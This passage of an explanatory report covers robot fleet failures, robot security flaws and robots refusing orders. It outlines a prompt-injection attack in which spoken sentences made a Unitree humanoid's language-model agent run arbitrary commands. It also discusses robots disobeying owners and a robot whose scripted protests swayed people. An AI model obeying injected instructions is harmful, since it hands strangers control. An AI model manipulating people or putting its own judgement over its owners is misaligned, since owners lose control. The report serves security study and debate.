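The accounts are compatible. If the connection failed and each car's self-check responded by stopping it, many cars would halt together without any fault in their brakes, sensors or steering, but this is still conjecture. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the city would publish its findings, according to the Chinese finance site FintecDaily. In July, neither the government nor Apollo Go had given details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and in September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what went wrong. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

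### One fault, many machines

Ordinary breakdowns don't explain a hundred cars stopping in one evening. Take a fleet of a million robots, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the expected number is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 failure a day.

On some days no robots fail, and on others two or three do. Ten or more would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. The probability that all million fail on the same day, written as a decimal, has about six million zeros before the first nonzero digit. A repair service could easily plan for such a fleet.

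In a common-cause failure, the robots share the thing that breaks, so multiplying their small individual chances of failure no longer works. Suppose the maker sends out one software update a week, and one update in 10,000 stops every robot that installs it. An owner would lose the robot to a bad update once in 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years, and would probably never notice the risk. Across the fleet, bad updates would cause an average of 100 stops a week, compared with seven from independent failures, and these stops would come a million at a time. If twenty makers ran fleets like this, one fleet would stop about every ten years.

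Testing individual robots doesn't reveal the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. One shared fault can produce the same average number of failures per robot as a million independent faults, but it leaves every owner without a robot on the same morning, whereas a few repair crews can handle independent faults as they occur.

Makers can limit the damage from bad updates by releasing them in stages. In a fleet of a million robots, if only 1% install the new software first, a fault that appears quickly stops 10,000 of them. Staging doesn't help if the servers that all the robots use fail, or if a fault lies dormant until a certain date. A backup server helps if the first one loses power, but if both run the same faulty program, they are likely to fail together.

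In San Francisco the common cause was external: a blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem, and because they ran the same software, many of them sent the same query. The blackout also cut power to Waymo's own facilities just as the company needed to bring cars in. Human drivers make mistakes at dark junctions too, but they don't all wait for answers from the same 70 people. Someone with access to the command channel could also stop a whole fleet on purpose, without any fault in the system.

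### When the connection drops

A robot that loses its connection can stop where it is, go to a safe place first, or carry on with its job.

Stopping on the spot is the simplest thing for a car to do, and may be the only option if its driving software has failed. A stopped car is a nuisance on a quiet side street, but on the Third Ring Road, stopped cars left passengers sitting between lanes of moving traffic. When many cars stop, they also block ambulances and each other.

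Smith wants the technical definitions to exclude this. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He has argued for years that the term needs a lower limit. In his view, a car that waits for remote help in a live lane, where a human driver would not stop, should arguably count as level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which does not rely on a person to take over.

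To drive to a safe place before stopping, a car needs working sensors, a map stored on board and planning software that runs without the servers. Zhu says the Wuhan cars should ideally have driven somewhere safe. Lu's car pulled off the carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still drive and may have been waiting for a signal from outside. Pulling over also creates a problem for a large fleet, because a hundred cars may need roadside space at the same time, and fire engines can't use a hard shoulder full of robotaxis.

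If a car loses its connection briefly, as in a tunnel, it is best for the passenger that it keeps driving. But while the connection is down, nobody can respond to the car's requests for help, alert it to a closed street or disable it remotely. If robots can work offline indefinitely, a thief can also block a stolen robot's signal to prevent its owner from controlling it remotely.

A sensible rule would combine the three. The robot would ignore a lost connection for a few seconds, head for the nearest suitable stopping place after a fixed time, and stop on the spot only when it can no longer rely on its own sensors or software. The timer should also run when the connection works but nobody answers, as happened in San Francisco.

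A household humanoid would need its own version of this rule. For example, it would have to finish helping someone out of bed before sitting down. The program for this has to run on the robot itself, because a robot that relies on the maker's servers for planning can't plan once it loses its connection.

### What changed in San Francisco

Waymo told the Commission that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer than the 32 requests a minute calculated above. This is probably more effective than hiring a few more assistants, but it is specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood would prompt different requests that a blackout marker would not resolve.

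The company also revised its emergency procedures and gave its hotline staff more training. At the hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised for the poor communication and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people they had added. The city's fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to take in their "avoid the area" notices automatically. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, would not commit to that during the hearing.

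The supervisors (the city's elected legislators) were not satisfied, but San Francisco has little power over robotaxis because state agencies regulate them. A state law passed in 2024, AB 1777, required operators to staff a line by July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds, compared with a wait of more than 50 minutes on the night of the blackout.

Some outside experts want further rules. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. The law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author want companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo, by contrast, told the Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the current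 rule-making. Simulations look like a better test than normal operation, which had not produced the kind of surge that caused the December failure.

Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data was confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the resulting criticism. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the figures but reserved the right to withhold similar data in future.

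### China's freeze on permits

China's response went much further. In April the authorities stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, summoned officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out full safety reviews.

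Existing services could continue, and Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally. But the freeze stopped companies that had no part in the Wuhan stoppage from expanding. Regulators had held back permits at least once before, for several months from late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

The freeze has ended at least in part. Bloomberg's sources said in July that the review had finished in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The ministries didn't answer Bloomberg's questions in April about the freeze or in July about its end.

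The evening's stoppage led to about four months without Baidu's service in Wuhan, longer than in some other cities. By late June the service was running again in Shenzhen, Chengdu and elsewhere, while rows of its cars stood under covers in a Wuhan car park, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. Residents saw some of the Wuhan cars back on the roads in July, a few with safety drivers. ifeng's technology desk relayed a report that service had partly returned by 3 August, with rides available in three outlying districts. FintecDaily's September report described completed trips in one of those districts and long waits without a car in another.

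China has also written a binding standard for automated driving. 王 describes a draft from June under which a car may receive remote assistance but must not depend on it to drive. If the connection becomes unstable or the assistance fails, the car must stop safely using its own systems. Regulators approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily. The standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person and sets rules for when and how a car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A Baidu subsidiary was among the companies that helped draft it, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Baidu presumably knows more about what happened in Wuhan than it has told the public, and it's unclear whether the other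 drafters had that information.

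## One credential, thousands of robots: DJI's vacuums and Unitree's humanoids

Nothing suggests that an outsider took control of the robotaxis in San Francisco or Wuhan, but other robots have been less secure. In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw that could let a stranger take over robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. In February 2026, the owner of a vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI reported that his credential also worked for about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people. There is no evidence that anyone used either flaw to hurt people.

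### DJI Romo, February 2026

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to write an app that logged in to DJI's servers with his robot's credential. The servers gave him access to live camera feeds, microphones and maps from nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

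A reporter for The Verge watched Azdoufal demonstrate the access on 10 February. His laptop listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, according to the report, which Digitpatrox reposted as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Given the serial number of a vacuum that belonged to the reporter's colleague, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Minutes later he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country.

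Azdoufal did not drive a stranger's robot in the demonstration, because DJI had already blocked steering, cameras and microphones. He said he had tried those functions earlier with a friend. DJI has acknowledged only a "theoretical potential" for outsiders to watch live video. So there is good evidence that he could read maps and status data from thousands of vacuums, but the claim that he could have steered them rests mainly on his own account.

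DJI's servers had authenticated him correctly, since the credential was genuine and belonged to a real customer. They failed to check his authorisation, meaning which robots he was allowed to command. A hotel would have the same fault if every guest's key card opened every room. A server should accept an order only if

the credential is genuine **and** the robot named in the order belongs to the holder of that credential.

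DJI's servers applied only the first condition. The company pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection between robot and server. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calls this true but irrelevant. Encryption stops people from reading a message in transit, but Azdoufal was a logged-in customer, and the server was sending him other people's data.

DJI says it found the fault in an internal review in late January, though Azdoufal doubts this. It released a first fix on 8 February but did not apply it to all its servers. On 10 February it told The Verge it had resolved the issue, about half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared on Azdoufal's screen. A second fix that day closed the gap, and by the next morning his app could no longer reach any robots, including his own. Owners did not have to do anything.

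Azdoufal said he had found at least two other weaknesses, and at least one remained open on 17 February, according to DroneXL. One let users access their own Romo's camera without the security PIN. The Verge considered another too serious to describe, and DJI promised a fix within weeks. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI reports that it has fully resolved the server fault and found no evidence that anyone misused customer data, but it does not mention these other weaknesses. It also lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, so a product can evidently pass such tests while its maker's servers lack a basic check.

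The second-generation Romo, announced in September 2026, has a "Local Data Mode" that cuts its internet connection, according to TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*. This should protect it from a repeat of the February fault. Owners who use the mode presumably can't control the vacuum from outside the home or receive fixes over the internet.

### A separate key for every vacuum

Another fault, in Shark vacuums, shows that giving each robot its own credential is not enough. Each vacuum had its own certificate, a digital proof of identity, for connecting to the maker's servers. But on some models the certificate also let its holder send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same server region. A researcher who goes by tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum he had bought, used it to control another, and watched that vacuum's camera feed as it drove around, according to The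 Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026).

In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one region. Of these devices, 673,816 sent a type of reply he took as confirmation that they would run remote commands. He did not try to control them, so the figure indicates how many machines an attacker might have reached. The attacker would have needed to take one vacuum apart first, but could have done the rest from anywhere.

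The second vacuum had a newer certificate with the correct limits, so nobody could have used it to attack other devices. But it still obeyed commands from a vacuum whose certificate lacked those limits. If a maker fixes the credentials of new robots but leaves the old credentials in service, attackers can still use the old ones to command the new robots.

Amazon, which runs the cloud service that Shark used, offers an auditing tool that flags this fault and rates it critical. SharkNinja, the maker, received the details on 11 March 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher recorded the fault as fixed on 20 July, 131 days later. There is no public evidence that criminals used it in the meantime. In 2024, though, hackers took over vacuums made by another company, Ecovacs, chased pets with them and shouted racist insults through their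 speakers.

### Unitree, September 2025

Owners connect a new Unitree robot to their Wi-Fi through Bluetooth. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that this set-up function accepted anyone with a certain key, which was the same in every robot. Makris had published the key in July 2025. Another flaw in the same function let an intruder run any program with full control of the robot's computer. The researchers called the combination UniPwn and disclosed it on 20 September. It affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

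A shared key lets an attacker use the same method on every robot. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could also search for other Unitree robots within radio range and infect them without human help. Makris also warned that an intruder could add a hidden program that blocks new software, so the owner could not repair the robot with an ordinary update.

The program they published only restarted a robot, so it did not demonstrate an outbreak, and no one has reported one since. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and run their machines.

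The researchers had first written to Unitree in May, and by their account the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September it replied publicly that "some users" had discovered vulnerabilities, that it had finished most of the fixes, and that it would deliver them "in the near future". In the full statement, in PC Gamer's *Horrible news*, Unitree also promises better technical protection but gives no date or version number. The official vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-35027* from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10, and lists humanoid software up to version 1.4.4 as affected.

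Version 1.4.5 was vulnerable to a different attack. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme described two ways to take over the G1 EDU, the edition for researchers, with software from version 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. One required an intruder to be within Bluetooth range and have that robot's secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would supply the key to any customer account without checking who owned the robot, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). A leaked key no longer exposed every robot, but Unitree's server, like DJI's, authenticated customers without checking which robots they were authorised to access.

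Laflamme also showed one hijacked G1 attacking another in the same room. This is better evidence for robot-to-robot spread than the 2025 warning, but a two-robot demonstration is little help in estimating how fast thousands would infect each other.

Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. On 1 September it released software that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The company had no security department until the second half of 2025.

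### A spoken command in Shanghai

Attackers can get into a robot by voice as well as through Bluetooth or stolen keys. At GEEKCon, a hacking competition held in Shanghai in late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security company Darknavy used speech to take over a Unitree humanoid that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). They exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent, the program that turns spoken orders into actions, and then used the robot to infect others, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025).

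The same team presented its work in Hamburg that December. The G1's agent uses a language model to interpret what people say. The researchers used carefully chosen sentences to get the model to run commands with full control of the robot's computer, as heise online's *39C3* describes. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an outsider's words reach the model as ordinary input and the model acts on them as instructions. It worked here because the agent had permission to do far more than household orders require.

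*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in which Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its handheld controller and rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. It was following Qu's orders, so this was hijacking rather than disobedience. A handheld controller is therefore a poor emergency stop if it works through software that an intruder has taken over.

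### How fast a repair has to be

Suppose that one robot in a fleet is infected and that the number of infected robots doubles every hour. After *t* hours there are 2^*t* of them, so the time to reach 10,000 is

*t* = log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 hours.

After twelve hours about 4,100 robots are infected, half of them in the final hour. The operator then has 77 minutes before the number passes 10,000. At the same rate, it would pass a million after a total of 20 hours.

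A real outbreak over Bluetooth would probably be slower, because a robot can infect only machines within range, usually tens of metres. It would spread quickly through a warehouse with hundreds of humanoids, then stop until someone moved an infected one to another site. A robot alone in a detached house might never come within range of another. But an attack through a flaw in the maker's servers would not be limited by range. Even if the number of infected robots doubled only once a day, it would reach 10,000 in about 13 days, roughly the time between DJI's discovery of its fault and the second fix.

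How fast a maker can fix a flaw depends largely on where the flaw is. DJI and SharkNinja fixed their servers, which protected every vacuum at once. UniPwn was in software on the robots, so each robot needed its own update. Until owners could get one, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised them to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on a separate Wi-Fi network.

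Some flaws can't be fixed in robots already sold. The Darknavy team found that the G1's radio remote control used no encryption and only weak authentication, and showed that a stranger could steer the robot without its pairing password. Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware could fix this. The researchers said the company had sold more than 50,000 G1s. That figure is hard to reconcile with market counts, since even the highest estimate for the first half of 2026 is about 30,000 humanoids from all Chinese makers combined.

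Robot makers have a poor record of documented fixes for security flaws. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly known flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the database had confirmed fixes for only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it. VicOne, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, helped build the database.

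### Which defence would have stopped which attack

Five defences come up often in discussions of fleet security, but they protect against different things.

| Defence | Attacks it would have stopped | Attacks it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | UniPwn's spread by means of one shared key | Romo, where the credential was already Azdoufal's own; Shark, where each vacuum had its own certificate |
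| Commands limited to one's own device | Romo, Shark, and the release of other people's G1 keys in 2026 | UniPwn, which did not go through a server |
| Signed updates | None of these | All of them, because no attacker sent a false update |
| Verified start-up | None of these, though it could remove a hidden program afterwards | All of them, at the moment of attack |
| Staged updates | None of these | All of them |

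The simplest and most valuable defence in these cases was for the server to check that the sender of each command owned the robot. This check needs no new hardware, and a tester with two accounts, each linked to its own robot, can test whether it is missing by trying to reach the second robot from the first account. The check has to cover every kind of request, including requests for keys, which is where Unitree's cloud service failed.

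Signed updates would have made no difference here, but a fleet still needs them. They prevent someone who breaks into the update server from replacing the software on every robot without also having the secret signing key. The maker can keep that key in a device that signs software without revealing it. Robots should also reject old versions, because an intruder could otherwise install one that has a genuine signature and a publicly known flaw.

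With verified start-up, the robot also checks its software every time it is switched on. A small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after. If an intruder has altered any of them, the robot refuses to start or loads a clean copy. This would help against the hidden program Makris described, which blocks updates. It would not fix the original flaw, because the vulnerable software was the maker's own and would pass the check, so a nearby robot could reinfect one that had been cleaned.

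Besides limiting the damage from a faulty update, releasing updates in stages gives staff time to notice a malicious one signed with a stolen key. But it delays urgent repairs. Suppose an infection that doubles every hour has reached 256 robots in a fleet of 10,000 when the fix is ready. If all the other robots can install the fix within an hour, the infection stops at about 500 robots. If the maker first tests the fix on 1% of the fleet for half an hour, the infection stops at about 720. That is a reasonable delay, because the test can show whether the fix itself breaks robots. If the test lasts a day, the whole fleet is infected before it ends.

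None of the five would have prevented the spoken attack, because the person needed no key and the maker's own software carried out the command. The remedy is to let the AI agent request movements from a fixed list but not run programs on the robot's computer. The agent might still misunderstand someone or follow a stranger's order to open a door, but it could no longer give the stranger control of the robot or infect the one next to it.

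All of these measures are meant to keep outsiders out, not to prevent the maker from taking control of the robots. Finisterre told The Verge that storing European customers' data on servers in the United States would not stop DJI's employees in China from reading it.

### Who should be able to switch off the fleet

If an attack gets through anyway, the robots can be disabled remotely until someone repairs them. The command has to go to the separate safety controller, because an intruder who controls a robot's main software can make it ignore the command, as Qu's robot ignored its controller. Even then, the command reaches only robots that are connected to the internet, while an infection can spread over Bluetooth without it.

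When an attack comes through the maker's servers, closing that channel is often better than stopping the robots. DJI did roughly this when it cut off the access that Azdoufal's app had used, and nobody's vacuum had to stop. Closing the channel is safe only if the robots can finish or abandon a task without a connection.

Someone must also hold the key to the remote disable. If each owner can disable only their own robot, a stolen key affects one household, but a million owners will not react within an hour to an attack they haven't heard of. The maker sees the whole fleet and is likely to notice an attack first, so it can respond fastest. But its staff can make mistakes, and it could use the same power to switch off a customer's robot for other reasons. A government could act if the maker went bankrupt or refused to help, but it would also gain a way to immobilise everyone's robots at once.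 The best division is probably to give owners full control over their own machines and the maker a fleet command that it can use only briefly and that others can review.

Requiring two people to approve the fleet command makes it harder to misuse. Suppose that five employees hold approval keys, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen or misused in a given year, and that these events are independent. If any one key were enough, the chance that someone could misuse the command that year would be

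1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If two of the five must approve, it falls to about 0.1%. The rule would slow an emergency response only slightly. If each employee can be reached promptly 90% of the time, at least two of the five are available 99.95% of the time, whereas a fixed pair would be available only 81% of the time. In the ten minutes it might take to find the second person, an infection that doubles every hour would grow by about 12%. The calculation fails if all five approve through the same login system, because one break-in there would yield every key, which is known as a common-cause failure.

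The stop command also needs its own channel. If it travels through the same servers as ordinary commands, an intruder in those servers can block it or send it without authorization. A separate channel would have its own servers and keys and connect directly to the safety controller, which would accept only stop commands from it. This adds cost, and an attacker can still jam the radio signal.

One answer to jamming is to let each robot work only while it keeps receiving a signed permission, renewed every few hours, for example. Blocking the signal then stops the robot instead of protecting an infection. But a failure of the permission server would also stop every robot, causing a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan without any attacker. Longer intervals make such an accident less likely, because staff have more time to repair the server, but they also give an infected robot more time to act.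 If the number of infected robots doubled every hour, it could grow 64-fold in the six hours between permissions.

A switch that can stop every robot is attractive to criminals and hostile states because they can use it without knowing how to steer a robot. An extortionist could demand money just by proving they had it. One flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, exposed its emergency stop to attackers. According to an INCIBE advisory described by Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an intruder on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. The advisory listed no fix.

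A robot's emergency stop button needs no password. But a stop command sent over a network may come from another continent, so the robot has to authenticate it and check that the sender is allowed to stop that particular robot.

For humanoids, a false stop could also injure people. In the simulation by Long and colleagues, the robot failed to stop upright from 3.6% of starting positions. If 50,000 humanoids in a fleet of a million were on their feet and moving when the command arrived, 1,800 would fall within a few seconds at that rate. The simulation included fast movements that household robots would rarely make, so the real rate might be lower.

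Makers can reduce the damage by dividing the fleet. Shark's certificates worked only within one server region, which was the only real limit on that flaw. If each of a hundred groups of robots had its own disable key, a thief with one key could stop 1% of the fleet. The safety controllers could instead stop 1% of the robots each minute, so staff who noticed a false command within five minutes could cancel it for 95% of the fleet. But if a real infection doubled every hour, the number of infected robots would roughly triple in the 100 minutes needed to stop the whole fleet, unless the maker first stopped the robots nearest to the known infections.

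## Robots built to refuse orders

Access controls make a robot reject commands from strangers. Some engineers also want robots to reject certain orders from their owners. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University built an early example with the NAO, a humanoid about 58 cm tall that weighs a little over 4 kg.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed that a robot should accept an order only if five conditions hold:

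1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it now.
4. Social role: the speaker's position obliges the robot to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it breaks no rule.

The fourth condition depends on rank. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. Armbrecht's *What if robots learn to say no?* reports that when someone told one of the Tufts robots to disable its obstacle detection, it replied, "You are not authorized to do that." For the fifth condition, the software classed as unsafe any action that might harm a person or the robot itself, and the robot could decline such actions.

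In one demonstration, the robot stood near the edge of a table and a person told it to walk forward. The robot had a program for walking and was free to start, the person had the authority to give the order, and no stored fact suggested danger, so the software accepted the order. It started the walking program, which first switched on the robot's sonar. The sonar detected no surface ahead. The program halted and stored the reason, and the robot answered that it could not comply because there was "no support ahead".

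The person repeated the order. The robot now had the missing surface in its memory, and a rule linked it to possible harm, so the order failed the fifth condition before the robot moved. The robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The software treated this promise as an exception to the harm rule, so when the person gave the order again, the robot walked off the table into the person's arms.

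The robot could not check whether the promise was true. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. They had also written the explanations for its refusals by hand. The demonstration shows that a program can refuse for a stated reason and reconsider when it gets an answer, but a few short exchanges are weak evidence of how well it would work in a household.

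### Asimov's second law

The best-known rules for robot obedience come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) introduced three laws, which *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

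Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey orders unless obeying would harm a human. A robot that followed it would have walked off the table at the first command, because self-protection, the Third Law, ranks below obedience. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, the Tufts robot in effect swaps the Second and Third Laws.

Asimov's law also gives every human the same authority. Briggs and Scheutz imagine a care robot that accompanies an elderly woman to a park. While she dozes on a bench, a prankster orders the robot to buy him a pizza, and it leaves her alone. The fourth Tufts condition would prevent this if the robot can tell who is speaking.

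The First Law's clause about inaction is a bigger problem for human control. A robot that ranked this clause above obedience would have to ignore an order to stop whenever its software predicted that stopping would let someone come to harm, even if the prediction was wrong.

### The case for refusal and the reply

People give orders with incomplete knowledge of the situation. In another of Briggs and Scheutz's examples, a distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil on the salad, unaware that the robot is still in the kitchen. It pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. If the robot had replied that it was at the stove, the owner would have corrected the order.

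Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, apply the same reasoning to "Runaround". An engineer casually sends a robot to fetch selenium, which he and a colleague need to survive, and the robot gets stuck circling the deposit because the order pulls it closer and the danger there pushes it away. If it had reported the danger at once, the engineer could have named another site or explained how urgent the job was. In this view, a refusal often leads to a better order. It can also protect third parties. The researchers describe a robot that tears a board off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank.

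However, every rule that lets a robot refuse orders also lets something other than the owner affect what the robot does. A faulty sensor or an intruder who feeds it false data can make it refuse a harmless order, and whoever writes the rules can include ones that serve the maker. Exceptions to the rules have the opposite weakness. As the promise to catch the robot showed, a liar can use them to make the robot follow a dangerous order.

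A bad refusal rule is also a common-cause failure in a fleet. If an update wrongly classed lifting a person as unsafe, every care robot that installed it would refuse to help its owner out of bed on the same morning. The robots would still have power and a connection, but for those owners the result would be much like a mass stoppage.

A robot can influence its owner by protesting an order, even if it would eventually obey. In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in Scientific American, people had to order a NAO robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it claimed to have just built. With some participants, the robot protested when told to knock down that tower. At the third command it knelt and made a sobbing noise, and it would have obeyed the fourth. Twelve of the 23 people who saw these protests left the tower standing, whereas everyone in the group without protests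 had the robot knock it down. The robot had nothing to lose, so its protests gave people no information about the tower. A maker could use the same technique to discourage owners from cancelling a subscription.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the rules depend on who would be harmed. When only the owner's property is at risk, the robot can object once and then comply if the owner insists. It should refuse an order that would injure someone else, even if the owner insists.

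### When disobedience serves the owner

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out mathematically when a robot does better by disobeying. In their model an owner gives a robot one order after another. The owner knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot has to infer the owner's wishes from the orders. Each possible action has features, such as how much clutter it removes. The owner's wishes are weights on these features, and the value of an action is the sum of weight × feature. The "autonomy advantage" is then

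Δ = average value of what the robot does − average value of what the owner ordered.

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. If the owner sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the ideal robot sometimes disobeys and has a positive Δ. The more mistakes the owner makes, the larger Δ can eventually become, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the owner wants.

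The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. For example, an owner tells the robot to leave a heap of paper on the kitchen table. Clearing it would be worth 4 points in tidiness. If the heap is junk mail that the owner hadn't looked at, a robot that clears it anyway does 4 points better than an obedient one. If it contains family letters worth 40 points to the owner, the robot does 36 points worse. A robot whose model covers clutter but not sentimental value sees no difference between the two heaps. If a share *p* of such heaps contains letters, its advantage is

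Δ = 4 − 40*p*,

so disobeying pays on average only if fewer than one heap in ten contains letters.

If the robot's model included a weight for keepsakes, the robot would have a possible explanation for the order and would be more likely to follow it. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the correct model, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

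The researchers also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one if it were the only order given. A robot with an adequate model should follow nearly any first order, because some set of wishes will usually make that order sensible. If many of the ten make no sense under any wishes the model can represent, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying.

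These results come from simulated owners whose mistakes follow a simple formula. Each situation is independent of the one before, so the model leaves out lasting damage, such as a burnt letter. Including such damage would strengthen the case for caution. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that designers should for now "err on the side of obedience".

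### Hard cases

Whether a robot obeys should depend on the command as well as the speaker. A six-year-old may reasonably ask it to pick up a toy but not to switch on the oven. Milli and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The robot has to recognise the speaker, and it will sometimes mistake an adult with a cold for a stranger. It could solve that for the oven by asking for confirmation in the owner's app, but it should stop without confirmation when a child shouts "stop".

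Refusing outright can also be the wrong response to someone without authority. Briggs and colleagues count it as a mistake when a care-home robot leaves the common room, where it is on duty, to follow a resident who says she needs help in her room. But if the robot just declines, she may be left without help, so it should call a member of staff. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a set of tests for robot models, treats such responses as separate skills. A model can refuse, ask a question, carry out the task within limits, recover from a failure or hand the problem to a person.

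An owner's order to hurt someone is easy to judge once the robot recognises it, because it fails the fifth condition. Recognising it can be hard, because the order need not mention violence. "Keep my father in his room" could mean imprisoning him. The robot also can't judge an order by the movement alone. Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that a robot tilts a kettle the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A maker could forbid household robots to restrain anyone, which would rule out the imprisonment but also stop a robot from holding a toddler back from the road.

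The case of the confused patient is harder because two people give conflicting instructions. A daughter has told the robot to give her father his tablets at eight, but he pushes them away. Software that attributes his refusal to confusion may not know that he has already taken the tablets, or that they made him dizzy yesterday. Asimov's clause about inaction would favour making him swallow them. A better robot would never use force. It would offer the tablets again later and tell the daughter or a nurse, who can find out why he refused and whether he understands the decision. He might also object to the robot telling them, but this leaves the decision to a person, and a missed dose is usually easier to correct than a forced one.

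Clarifying questions suit ambiguous orders, like the one about the father's room, but a robot should refuse a plainly wrong order, such as one to hit him. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that asks for clarification of such an order, instead of clearly refusing, can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders.

### How today's models refuse

The Tufts robot refused orders by following rules that its designers had written out. When an AI model plans a robot's actions, refusals depend on the model's training and standing instructions, so researchers have to test how reliably it refuses.

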